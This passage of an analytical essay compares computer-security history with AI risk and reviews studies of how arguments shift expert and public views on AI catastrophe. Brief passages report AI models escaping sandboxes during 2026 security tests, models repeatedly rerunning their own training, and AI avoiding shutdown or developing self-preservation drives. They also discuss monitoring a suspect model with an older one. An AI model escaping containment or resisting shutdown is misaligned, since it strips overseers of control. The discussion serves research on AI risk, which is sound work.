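Odlyzko's explanation is that computers are only one part of a larger system that includes paper records, laws, banks and people who know each other. In the 1980s, while engineers worked on secure digital signatures, businesses adopted signatures sent by fax, which are easy to forge. Fax signatures worked because a forged one could seldom do much harm alone, since a deal also involved meetings, phone calls and bank transfers that a forger would have had to fake. Electronic voting machines are insecure too, so election officials moved towards keeping a paper record that they could check afterwards.

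Attackers also have human limitations. A clever thief who steals money electronically usually needs help to launder it, and the more people who help, the more likely one of them is to do something stupid. Attackers also have limited time, and Odlyzko notes that they left many known weaknesses alone for a long time.

He concludes that engineers should stop aiming for perfect security and instead build systems that keep logs an intruder can't erase, check each transaction against its context, and mix different components so that no attacker can easily understand the whole. He even recommends making the software deliberately confusing to outsiders.

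Odlyzko says the past half-century has taught us that people "are incapable of building secure systems", a premise that would support Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. He is calm about this only because he thinks society doesn't need secure systems, so a sceptic who borrows his argument has to show that society doesn't need reliably aligned AI either.

Other security researchers have judged the record more harshly. Eugene Spafford of Purdue University wrote in CERIAS's *Rethinking computing insanity, practice and research* (2008) that information security was "almost certainly worse" than in the 1960s. The cost of hardware had fallen by a factor of tens of millions, yet people still used basic designs from that decade and suffered from problems experts had known about for just as long. He partly blamed the habit of using one general-purpose system for everything, which he compared to buying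 one model of speedboat for bass fishing, icebreaking and carrying oil.

Spafford is judging the quality of the systems, and Odlyzko is judging how well society copes with them, so both could be right. Spafford's measure is the relevant one for whether engineers can make an AI system do what they intend. Odlyzko's is more relevant to whether people would survive if engineers couldn't.

Bellovin is less pessimistic than Spafford about what engineers can do. He says they have produced high-quality software "when people cared enough (and paid enough)", and that the programs in telephone exchanges and aircraft, despite plenty of problems, have a much better record than most. If he is right, the poor record elsewhere reflects unwillingness to pay as well as the difficulty of the problem. Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC similarly wrote in 2025 that people know how to build secure products but lack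 sufficient commercial reasons to do so. This is mildly encouraging about engineering, but the lack of commercial incentive is rather discouraging because AI developers also lose time and money when they put safety first.

Bellovin also tells a story about a weakness in official standards. After the Morris worm, he reread the US Defense Department's security criteria and found nothing that would have stopped it. An older colleague disagreed, saying that a system with one of the higher ratings would have been safe because the rating required a thorough search for bugs. A law requiring AI developers to make sure their systems were aligned would have the same weakness, because the developers would still need to know how to do it.

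### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

Odlyzko's explanation depends partly on attackers lacking time and help. AI agents ease both shortages, so the autumn of 2026 was an early test of whether society would continue to cope.

In a 24 November post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining software designed for testing an organisation's defences with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. The agents were faster and cheaper than people working without such tools, searched more exhaustively and learned immediately from failed attempts. Some victims suffered outages, and others lost control of their systems.

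The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses were new, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. A sceptic can take this as good news, because known defences still work and attacks at this speed leave plenty of traces for defenders to notice.

But the NCSC was describing attacks that good practice *could* prevent, and the organisations attacked had not followed it. Many had got away with this for years. An attacker's agent can now find in minutes a forgotten login key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. A shortage of people with the time to look had protected those organisations, and that protection weakened in only a few months. This may be the most useful lesson of the episode for safety researchers, since some of the reassurance about AI also depends on what systems can't yet do.

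The NCSC's evidence is also biased, because an agency hears mostly about attacks that somebody notices. A quiet attack through an unknown flaw would probably go unreported. The NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

A week later the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test the AI Security Institute had built, in which nobody had planted a flaw for them to find. The NCSC advised organisations to expose less of their equipment to the internet and to install patches within hours. Its November report covered real attacks up to that point, so this result doesn't contradict it, but it does make the report a poor guide to attacks by the newest models.

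Schneier wrote in 2018 that he expected people to see new security risks from AI "coming long before they get here". In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, did warn that AI would transform hacking within months, and on 22 September Martin reported that no comparable rise in attacks had yet followed. But the NCSC later dated the rise to September, only about three months after the warning, and many organisations did not use that time to prepare.

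Odlyzko's pattern has held so far, with much damage but no giant disaster. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency, compares the next few years to a forest fire that does widespread harm but also clears the brush that makes such fires dangerous. Organisations that repair their old systems, before or after an attack, may end up more secure than they were, but the comparison assumes that recovery is possible.

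### Two opposing calculations

Each side can support its reading with simple arithmetic. Suppose a system has 300 flaws, and each independently has a 1% chance of being one that an attacker can exploit. The chance that at least one is exploitable is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Now suppose that an attacker has to get through three independent layers of protection, such as a login, a barrier between two networks, and a monitor that blocks unusual behaviour. If the attacker has a 10% chance at each, the chance of getting through all three is

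0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

A breach looks almost certain in the first calculation and almost impossible in the second because they assume different strengths for a single layer. Both could describe parts of the same system, since a flaw in one layer only gets the attacker as far as the next. If each of the three layers were a program with 300 such flaws, each would have a 95% chance of containing a gap, and the chance that all three did would be about 86%. Engineers would have to leave a layer with only about ten such flaws to reduce its chance of containing a gap to 10%.

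That is sometimes possible if the layer is small and does very little. Bellovin gives the example of a shop that keeps customers' card numbers on a separate machine. The machine accepts only two commands, one to store a number and one to pay for an order with it. Neither reads the numbers out, so someone who breaks into the shop's website probably can't steal them all. Few programs are less like this than an AI model, which is valuable because it accepts almost any request.

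Neither calculation is reliable, however, because both assume that flaws are independent, and flaws often share a cause. Suppose the 300 flaws come from ten mistakes, each copied into thirty places, and that either all thirty copies of a mistake are exploitable or none are. Each flaw still has a 1% chance of being exploitable, but the chance that at least one is exploitable falls from 95% to about 10%. The bad outcome becomes rarer but much worse, because at least thirty flaws are then exploitable. Schneier worries about "class breaks", in which one discovery lets an attacker into every system of a certain type, and Spafford's complaint about uniform systems is partly about this.

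Flaws can also combine. A program may have one flaw that reveals a little information and another that is harmless unless the attacker has that information. Three hundred flaws make 44,850 pairs, and nobody checks them all. These combinations push the chance of a breach back up.

Layers also fail together, for example when the same administrator's password opens all three or the same company wrote the software for each. If an attacker who gets past the first layer then has a 50% chance of getting past each of the others, the chance of getting past all three is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, which is 25 times the original 0.1%. Dan Geer, a security analyst, argues in an essay for the Hoover Institution that complexity hides such connections, so the people who calculate 0.1% may not know that their layers depend on one another.

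The 0.1% is also the chance of success for a single attempt. With a thousand independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from failures, while a defender who notices them can fix the weakness. The number of attempts matters more than it used to because AI agents can keep trying without tiring and at little cost.

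Shared causes therefore tend to make the pessimists' 95% too high and the optimists' 0.1% too low. The same caution applies to the layers of protection that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend for AI. A company might test a model, monitor its work and restrict its access, and treat these as three separate chances to catch a problem. If it uses copies of that model to run the tests and do the monitoring, one fault in training could weaken all of them. Layers are still worth having, and Geer thinks they are the only answer for services that can't avoid a single point of failure. But anyone who multiplies the layers' failure rates should first ask what could defeat them all at once.

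### Where the comparison breaks

In computer security, the opponent is usually someone outside the system, or sometimes a dishonest employee. An AI developer, by contrast, might create its own opponent despite trying not to. *AI safety mindset* describes the task as configuring a smarter-than-human AI so that it doesn't become adversarial.

A misaligned system might already have the access that an outside attacker has to win, which makes the problem worse in one respect. But developers choose the system's training, can examine its internal activity, and can run it thousands of times in situations of their own design. If they succeed at alignment, there is no opponent left to defend against. Security engineers have never been able to train hackers to be honest, so decades of failure to keep hackers out are little evidence about whether developers will succeed at alignment.

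Yudkowsky answers that a system can cause this kind of trouble without being hostile, simply by searching hard for ways to achieve its goal, some of which its designers will not have foreseen. Epoch's models did this on a small scale with their repeated training runs. The models that reached real systems in the summer of 2026 are more ambiguous evidence. Their escapes show that the barriers around AI models have the same ordinary gaps as other networks, but the models were taking part in security tests, so the escapes are not clear evidence that the models had goals of their own.

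Another difference is that most security losses are recoverable. Banks reverse fraudulent payments, and companies restore their files from backups. Some losses are permanent, as when thieves publish medical records, but society has carried on despite them. Odlyzko's argument depends on this, since the forged fax was tolerable only because it could do little harm. The sceptics' precedent is a long run of recoverable failures, so it is good evidence about AI failures that resemble a large data theft or a week of closed hospitals, but weak evidence about a permanent loss of control.

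Defenders can also use the same tools as attackers. The British government found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical, when it tested AI on its own networks. It has allocated £60 million to the first phase of a national network of defensive agents. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage", because they own the systems under attack, can change them and can decide what counts as acceptable behaviour.

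Chismon is less optimistic about the short term. An attacker's agent can easily tell when it has succeeded, but a defender's agent has no such clear signal. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, while a failed defence can shut down the company, so a person has to approve each defensive step and answer for it. Here the gap between checkable and open-ended work favours the attacker.

If the opponent is itself an AI system, using the same tools is riskier, because they may share its fault. A developer that suspects its newest model could monitor it with an older one that it has more reason to trust, but the older model would be less capable. Network defenders don't face this choice, since their software has no goals of its own that could lead it to help an intruder.

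Human attackers also have motives that limit the damage. In 2007, Bellovin thought there weren't more worms capable of bringing down the internet only because they were "bad for (evil) business". Most hackers worked for profit, and thieves and spammers need a working internet. The NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, though it will make them faster and more efficient. Some of the disasters that Odlyzko found missing may be missing because nobody capable of causing them wanted to. A misaligned AI system would have a similar reason for restraint while it still relied on people to run its data centres, but not necessarily after that.

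## Whether arguments change the views of AI researchers

Researchers' reactions to the case for AI catastrophe are a poor guide to whether it is right, because people can reject sound arguments and accept bad ones. Their reactions still matter because they build AI systems and governments ask them for advice. If researchers object mainly because they have never heard the replies to their objections, explaining those replies should change some minds. Several studies since 2022 have tried this, with modest results.

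### Gates's interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about the future of AI and its dangers. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of them at random from submissions to two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and found the other five through recommendations. The researchers' median age was about 30, and 38 were doctoral students. The interviews took place months before ChatGPT was released, and Gates's example of a surprisingly capable system was GPT-3, which could do some translation and write some code.

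Gates put two arguments to the researchers. The first was the alignment problem, which Gates illustrated with an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Gates pointed out that engineers struggle to turn such wishes into mathematics a system can optimise. The second, a version of instrumental convergence, was that a highly intelligent system would have an incentive to stop people from shutting it off.

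Of 95 researchers, 55 called the alignment argument valid at some point and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 said both in the same conversation. Some may have changed their minds as they talked. Others may have been thinking aloud about an unfamiliar idea, since only 41% had heard of AI alignment, though 76% had heard of AI safety in some form.

One common objection was that developers would solve alignment in the normal course of building AI, although Gates's team warns that this category covers very different answers. Some researchers said that humans have alignment problems too, and that this limits how much worse a machine's could be. Others expected developers to test systems and catch faults before release, or thought that nobody would write an objective that caused the problem. Researchers who objected to the second argument mostly said that designers would not build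 in such an incentive, or that people or other AI systems would be watching. Seventeen researchers worried more about misuse than about misaligned systems. Non-specialists raise similar objections, though AI's lack of a body was not a common objection among the researchers.

Three-quarters of the researchers said at some point that people would eventually build AGI, which Gates described loosely as AI that could perhaps replace all current human jobs. Thirty said at some point that it would never happen, and people who thought so were seldom worried about it. Nine of the 30 also gave a date for its arrival. Gates's team checked four of the nine and found that they gave the date later in the conversation than they said "never", which suggests that talking about AGI had made it seem more possible to them.

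### What the interviews changed

Gates asked 58 of the researchers whether they had changed their minds about anything during the interview. Twenty-four (41%) said yes, 22 said no, and 12 gave ambiguous answers. The 58 are not a fair sample, because Gates added the question partway through the project and tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds. If none of the 39 researchers who weren't asked changed their minds, the share among all 97 was 25%.

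Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it led them to do something new at work. Even if the other 15 researchers would all have said no, the figures would be 43% and 12% of all 97.

That is a lot for one conversation, but the question was vague. Gates asked for a yes or no, but not which way the person's beliefs had moved, so someone who became more convinced that the fears were overblown could also say yes. Gates both conducted the interviews and sent the emails, which may have encouraged polite answers. There was no comparison group, so some of the 42 might have changed their views that year anyway.

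People who said during the interview that they had changed their minds were much more likely to report a lasting effect later (a correlation of 0.49, among 50 people). This suggests that their first answers were informative, though politeness could explain both answers. Stated interest in working on alignment was a worse guide to what people did later. Of the 55 people who discussed such work, 13 sounded open to it, but none of the 12 who later did something new at work had expressed such interest. Almost all of the 13 wanted to learn more first, or wanted a specific research question or some incentive. Agreeing with an argument may therefore do little to change a researcher's work unless a problem that suits their skills is available.

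The counts of objections are less reliable than the follow-up figures because someone had to read each transcript and decide which labels fitted. The follow-up answers needed no such interpretation. One person, who was not the interviewer, did most of the labelling. Gates helped and made occasional corrections but did not check every label. The labelling was not blinded, so a labeller's expectations about a speaker could influence how they read an ambiguous remark.

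Gates's team also found that researchers at higher-ranked universities were more sympathetic to the two arguments (a correlation of 0.37, among 67 people). This is evidence against the idea that only people on the fringes of the field take the arguments seriously. But the team examined dozens of relationships without correcting for how many they tested, so some will look meaningful by chance.

### Field's survey

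For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) transcribed 42 of Gates's interviews, had the language model Claude extract the main objections, and reworded the top nine as survey statements, some of them favourable to AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 responded. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, whatever else it can do.

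Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Before they read anything about AI risk, their answers were:

| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 |
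| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 |

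None of the familiar objections had majority support. Since 43% thought the risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have held both views. The two are consistent, because people can exaggerate a danger that still deserves attention, but describing the debate as one between believers and deniers leaves out anyone who holds both.

The safety researchers' averages look very different from everyone else's, but they may come from only seven people. All nine averages are multiples of 1/7 (1.86 is about 13/7 and 4.71 is about 33/7), as they would be if seven people had answered. The percentages Field gives for respondents' careers also fit a total of 86 people better than 111. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey, so they are also a narrow sample of their profession.

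Respondents who thought the risks were overstated were more likely to regard future AIs as tools and to believe they could be switched off. Those who expected self-preservation drives were more likely to think researchers should be concerned. Field concludes that experts hold one of two world views, "AI as a controllable tool" or "AI as an uncontrollable agent". Experts with the first view also wanted AGI sooner and knew fewer AI safety terms.

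"World views" may be too strong a term for these. Field counted two answers as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so plenty of respondents must hold a mixture of views. Still, the pattern may help explain why a good reply to one objection seldom changes someone's overall view. Whether AI is a tool and whether people can switch it off are logically separate questions, but a sceptic who gives up one objection often still holds the other.

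### The reading experiment

Field then had each person read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and rate the statements again. One was an essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why alignment is difficult. Another was Bill Joy's well-known warning about dangerous technologies, mostly ones other than AI. A third came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future. The last, a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI, mentioned neither AGI nor extinction and served as the baseline.

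People were slightly more concerned on average after reading, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and no text clearly raised concern more than the others. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing. When asked what was wrong with their text, one reader complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to extrapolating from a graph.

The experiment could have detected only a large effect. Eighty-seven people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. If the changes in their answers had a standard deviation of one point on the five-point scale, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.85 points between the average effects of two texts. Five minutes of reading rarely changes people's views that much on any subject. If the 24 people who dropped out included those who were annoyed by the texts, the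 remaining readers would also look more receptive than experts in general. The result therefore rules out a dramatic change in views but is compatible with a small, useful one.

### Whether knowing more makes researchers worry more

Many experts did not know the basic terms of AI safety. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results, 21% is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well. In the paper's table, 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so at least 37% knew something about it.

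Experts who knew AI safety terms worried more about the risks. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Those familiar with instrumental convergence were also less likely to agree that the risks are overstated, though the correlation was only −0.23. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

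That may be true, but the link could arise without anyone learning anything. People who already worry about AI have a reason to read about it, and so pick up the vocabulary. Those who enjoy long theoretical arguments may be more likely both to read this literature and to believe it. Most people also learn these terms from colleagues or online groups who take the danger seriously, and may adopt their opinions along with the terms.

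The safety researchers could produce much of the correlation by themselves. They made up about 9% of the sample, and their average on "catastrophic risks are overstated" was 1.3 standard deviations below the overall average. Suppose that their familiarity with instrumental convergence was 1.5 standard deviations above it. Even if familiarity made no difference among the other 91%, the correlation across the whole sample would be about

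−(0.09 / 0.91) × 1.3 × 1.5 ≈ −0.19,

which is most of the −0.23 that Field found. To check this, Field would have to repeat the calculation without the safety researchers.

Knowing the term is also different from knowing the idea. Since 51% expected advanced AIs to develop self-preservation drives and 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, at least 14% expected roughly what the theory predicts without knowing its name. Researchers could test whether learning about such ideas causes concern by teaching some people, chosen at random, and not others. The reading experiment did this on a tiny scale, and a course lasting several weeks would be a much better test.

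### Eight weeks of argument

Five minutes of reading or an hour of conversation may be too little to change someone's view. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. Some were experts on the threats, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. Neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

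Critics replied that the two sides had hardly engaged with each other, and that many participants had never heard the case for AI risk made well. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report a second attempt, in April and May 2023, designed to meet those criticisms. They recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers or generalists familiar with the subject. Over eight weeks, the skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group a median of 31. Participants read background material, argued on an online forum, and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks in which each person had to summarise the other's view.

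Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term covered only extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population under a million, or its economy under $1 trillion a year, for a million years. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Arguments may not have caused even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after GPT-4's release. One moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI "takeover", which the definition of catastrophe excluded. Only one cited anything like a new argument, namely a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose. Among the skeptics, five raised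 their forecasts and four lowered them, excluding one who corrected a typo.

The participants were also unusually hard to persuade. Rosenberg and colleagues had chosen them because they disagreed strongly, and the skeptics had already been through a tournament built around persuasion and ended it with risk estimates below 1%. Many of Gates's interviewees, by contrast, were hearing the arguments for the first time. Prior commitment may matter in other settings too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that at a public event at Harvard in 2026, no self-described expert raised their estimate of the risk and 20% lowered it.

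Experts in other fields don't often convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes scholars who had collaborated with their intellectual opponents. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

### What kept the two sides apart

At the end of the project, each participant wrote down the best arguments for both sides, and the summaries largely matched what the other side would have said, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. The skeptics argued that many separate things would have to go wrong by 2100, that killing everyone is very hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned group thought that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, that alignment is a hard problem nobody knows how to solve, and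 that competition makes AI companies careless.

Both the skeptics and the concerned group thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, with median probabilities of 90% and 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics expected a long tail of tasks to still require people, and some thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage.

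The gap almost closed when the forecasts covered a longer period and a broader definition of harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives medians of 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group on at least one very bad outcome from AI within a thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population, or widespread misery. Broadening the definition without lengthening the period narrowed the gap much less. Asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the skeptics said 1% and the concerned group 32%. Many skeptics did not find their own numbers reassuring, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

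The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Yet learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. In Rosenberg and colleagues' example of a fairly informative crux, a skeptic who starts at 1% would move to about 0.4% after a no and to about 3.4% after a yes, which is still a skeptical forecast.

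Skeptics said demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and AISI are closer to such demonstrations than anything they could have seen in early 2023, but people regained control each time, which is also what skeptics predict. Another informative crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. That may be reasonable, since people whose judgment you trust may have noticed something you missed. But it also means that a whole group can keep its view because each member is waiting for the others to change theirs.

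Different views of history underlay the specific disagreements. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps. A reader of the Institute's summary suggested that they had little choice, because anyone predicting a break with the past must rely on theory, while skeptics can point to the record. Another reader answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with a good forecasting record is a strong sign that it is wrong too.

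The second reader's point would be stronger if superforecasters had done better at predicting AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the 38 tournament questions with known answers and finds that superforecasters did worse on AI than the experts. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and the experts had given 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

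But this doesn't prove that safety researchers were right about catastrophe. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who made better short-term forecasts did not hold noticeably different views about long-term risk. Both groups were also too optimistic about green technology, so the experts were not simply better at foreseeing change.

### What worries AI researchers most

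Participants in all these studies were presented with the arguments. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. They analysed 4,260 survey responses from 92 countries, and 3,718 people answered this open question. They think this is the largest survey of AI researchers so far.

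The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, and alignment and control for 4.0%. Another 1.4% had no worries, including one who wrote, "Nothing, it's just a software." O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI researchers mostly regard AI as a "normal" technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and that talk of extinction gives a false picture of the field.

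Karanam, who sorted most of the answers into categories, writes that the 3.4% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. Adding the categories for alignment, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment brings the total to 12%. That is an upper limit, since one answer could fall into as many as three categories and some of these worries had nothing to do with catastrophe. Even by this count, most researchers' main worry was something else.

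Asking researchers for their greatest worry also doesn't measure how likely they think a given danger is. AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the source of the 5% median that Bengio cites, asked directly for the probability of extinction-level harm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because he thought many of its questions assumed a doomer's point of view, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He has a point, since asking for the probability of extinction invites people to treat it as a live possibility. But asking only for the greatest worry leaves out every other danger a researcher is concerned about. A researcher could put the probability of extinction at 5%, agree with Field's statement that colleagues should be concerned about it, and still name misinformation, which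 is already happening, as their greatest worry.

The results also depend on who answered. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers. Their response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, and only 5.3% of those invited finished it. About 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so we can learn less from the survey about the companies that build the most capable systems.

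The survey came out in March 2026, but researchers answered it in June and July 2024, before agents could do most of what they do now. In a newer study, described in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), 272 specialists from 37 countries ranked AI risks. They judged AI a severe threat to national security, finance and information technology, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). But these were experts on AI risk, and people who choose that field probably worry more than the average machine learning researcher, so the difference from the 2024 answers does not show that opinion has shifted.

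In the 2024 survey, researchers who expected AGI were more likely to worry about catastrophe, as in Gates's interviews. Just over half (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, though the survey did not define the term. Few researchers in either group named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, but the share was higher among those who agreed (about 5%) than among those who disagreed (1%), who were far more likely to name hype. If researchers come to believe in AGI first and worry afterward, new AI systems may change more of their minds than further argument does.

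## Whether arguments change the views of the public

Most people have heard much less about AI risk than the researchers and forecasters in those studies, so the arguments are more likely to be new to them, and their opinions seem easier to change. The best-known evidence comes from a single evening at Harvard with no comparison group, but randomised experiments since 2024 have also found small shifts towards concern.

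### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard about his and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had gathered counterarguments from colleagues and AI safety researchers. For example, he asked whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

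*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, covers an event that about 180 people attended. Of these, 129 filled in an anonymous survey beforehand, and the analysis uses the 89 who answered both before and after. The main question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies carried on "largely unimpeded". People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%.

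The median answer rose from the 40–60% range before the event to the 60–80% range afterwards. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 gave the same answer both times.

The median appears to have changed much more than the mean, partly because answers were grouped into 20-point ranges and each was counted as the middle of its range. A shift from 59% to 61% would therefore count as 20 points, while a shift from 41% to 59% would count as no change. The median can also jump a whole range when only a few people near the middle of the audience cross a boundary. The mean, which changed by about six points, is therefore a better guide to the size of the change.

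People who had heard less about the subject moved more:

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 (60%) | 6 (40%) | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 (39%) | 16 (52%) | 3 (10%) | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 (22%) | 24 (75%) | 1 (3%) | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0 | 8 (80%) | 2 (20%) | −4 |
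| Everyone | 89 | 29 (33%) | 54 (61%) | 6 (7%) | +6 |

The last row includes one person who had heard nothing about the arguments before and raised their estimate. Two experts (20%) became less worried, which is too few to show that experts in general would react this way.

The people who came were also unusually worried to begin with. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, in the words of the statement Schneier signed in 2023. In a poll that year, 70% of American voters agreed with the same sentence, and in 2024 about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. After the event, 96% of attendees agreed, and the share who agreed strongly had risen from 73% to 85%.

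The question also told people to assume that nobody would do much to restrain the companies, so an answer of 70% isn't an overall estimate of the risk. Suppose someone puts the risk at 70% without restraint and 10% with it, and thinks the two situations equally likely. Their overall estimate is 40%.

### What the likelihood ratios measure

Kestin and Soares report likelihood ratios, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the same data. One hypothesis is that a person who changes their answer is equally likely to raise or lower it. The other is that the chance of raising it is whatever value best fits the data.

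Nine of the people who had heard only a little about the arguments changed their answers, and all nine raised them. If each was equally likely to raise or lower their answer, the chance of this was (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512. The best-fitting hypothesis is that everyone who changes their answer raises it, which makes the result certain, so the likelihood ratio is 512:1 in favor of that hypothesis.

In the whole audience, 29 of the 35 people who changed their answers raised them. The best-fitting chance of an upward move is 29/35, so the ratio is

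(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734.

These ratios somewhat overstate the evidence, because the second hypothesis fits the data so well only because it was chosen after the results were in. A stricter comparison averages over every chance of an upward move from 0 to 100%, treating each as equally plausible beforehand. By my arithmetic, this lowers the ratios to about 51:1 for the newcomers and 588:1 for everyone.

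Even the lower figures make it very unlikely that the upward shift was due to chance, but they don't show what caused it. If nobody had been persuaded and 29 people had given a higher answer to please the speaker, the ratio would be just as high. Anonymity reduces the pressure to please him but doesn't remove it, because people answered the same questions again about an hour later and could easily guess what Soares hoped they would say.

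Self-selection is a separate problem. The 40 people who answered only the first survey may have left early because they were unimpressed. If none of them changed their minds, the share who raised their estimates would be 22% instead of 33%. People who accept an invitation to a talk on an alarming subject may also be more open to its message than those who decline.

Kestin and Soares had a stake in the result, since Soares gave the talk and Kestin ran the conversation. They list most of these weaknesses themselves. But the event had no control group of similar people who answered twice without hearing the talk, so they could not measure how much answers would have changed anyway.

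They also asked about familiarity only in the second survey, after the talk. People who were surprised by the talk may have decided that they had known little before, while those who left unconvinced may have felt more expert. This could explain some of the pattern in the table, and asking the question before the talk would have avoided the problem.

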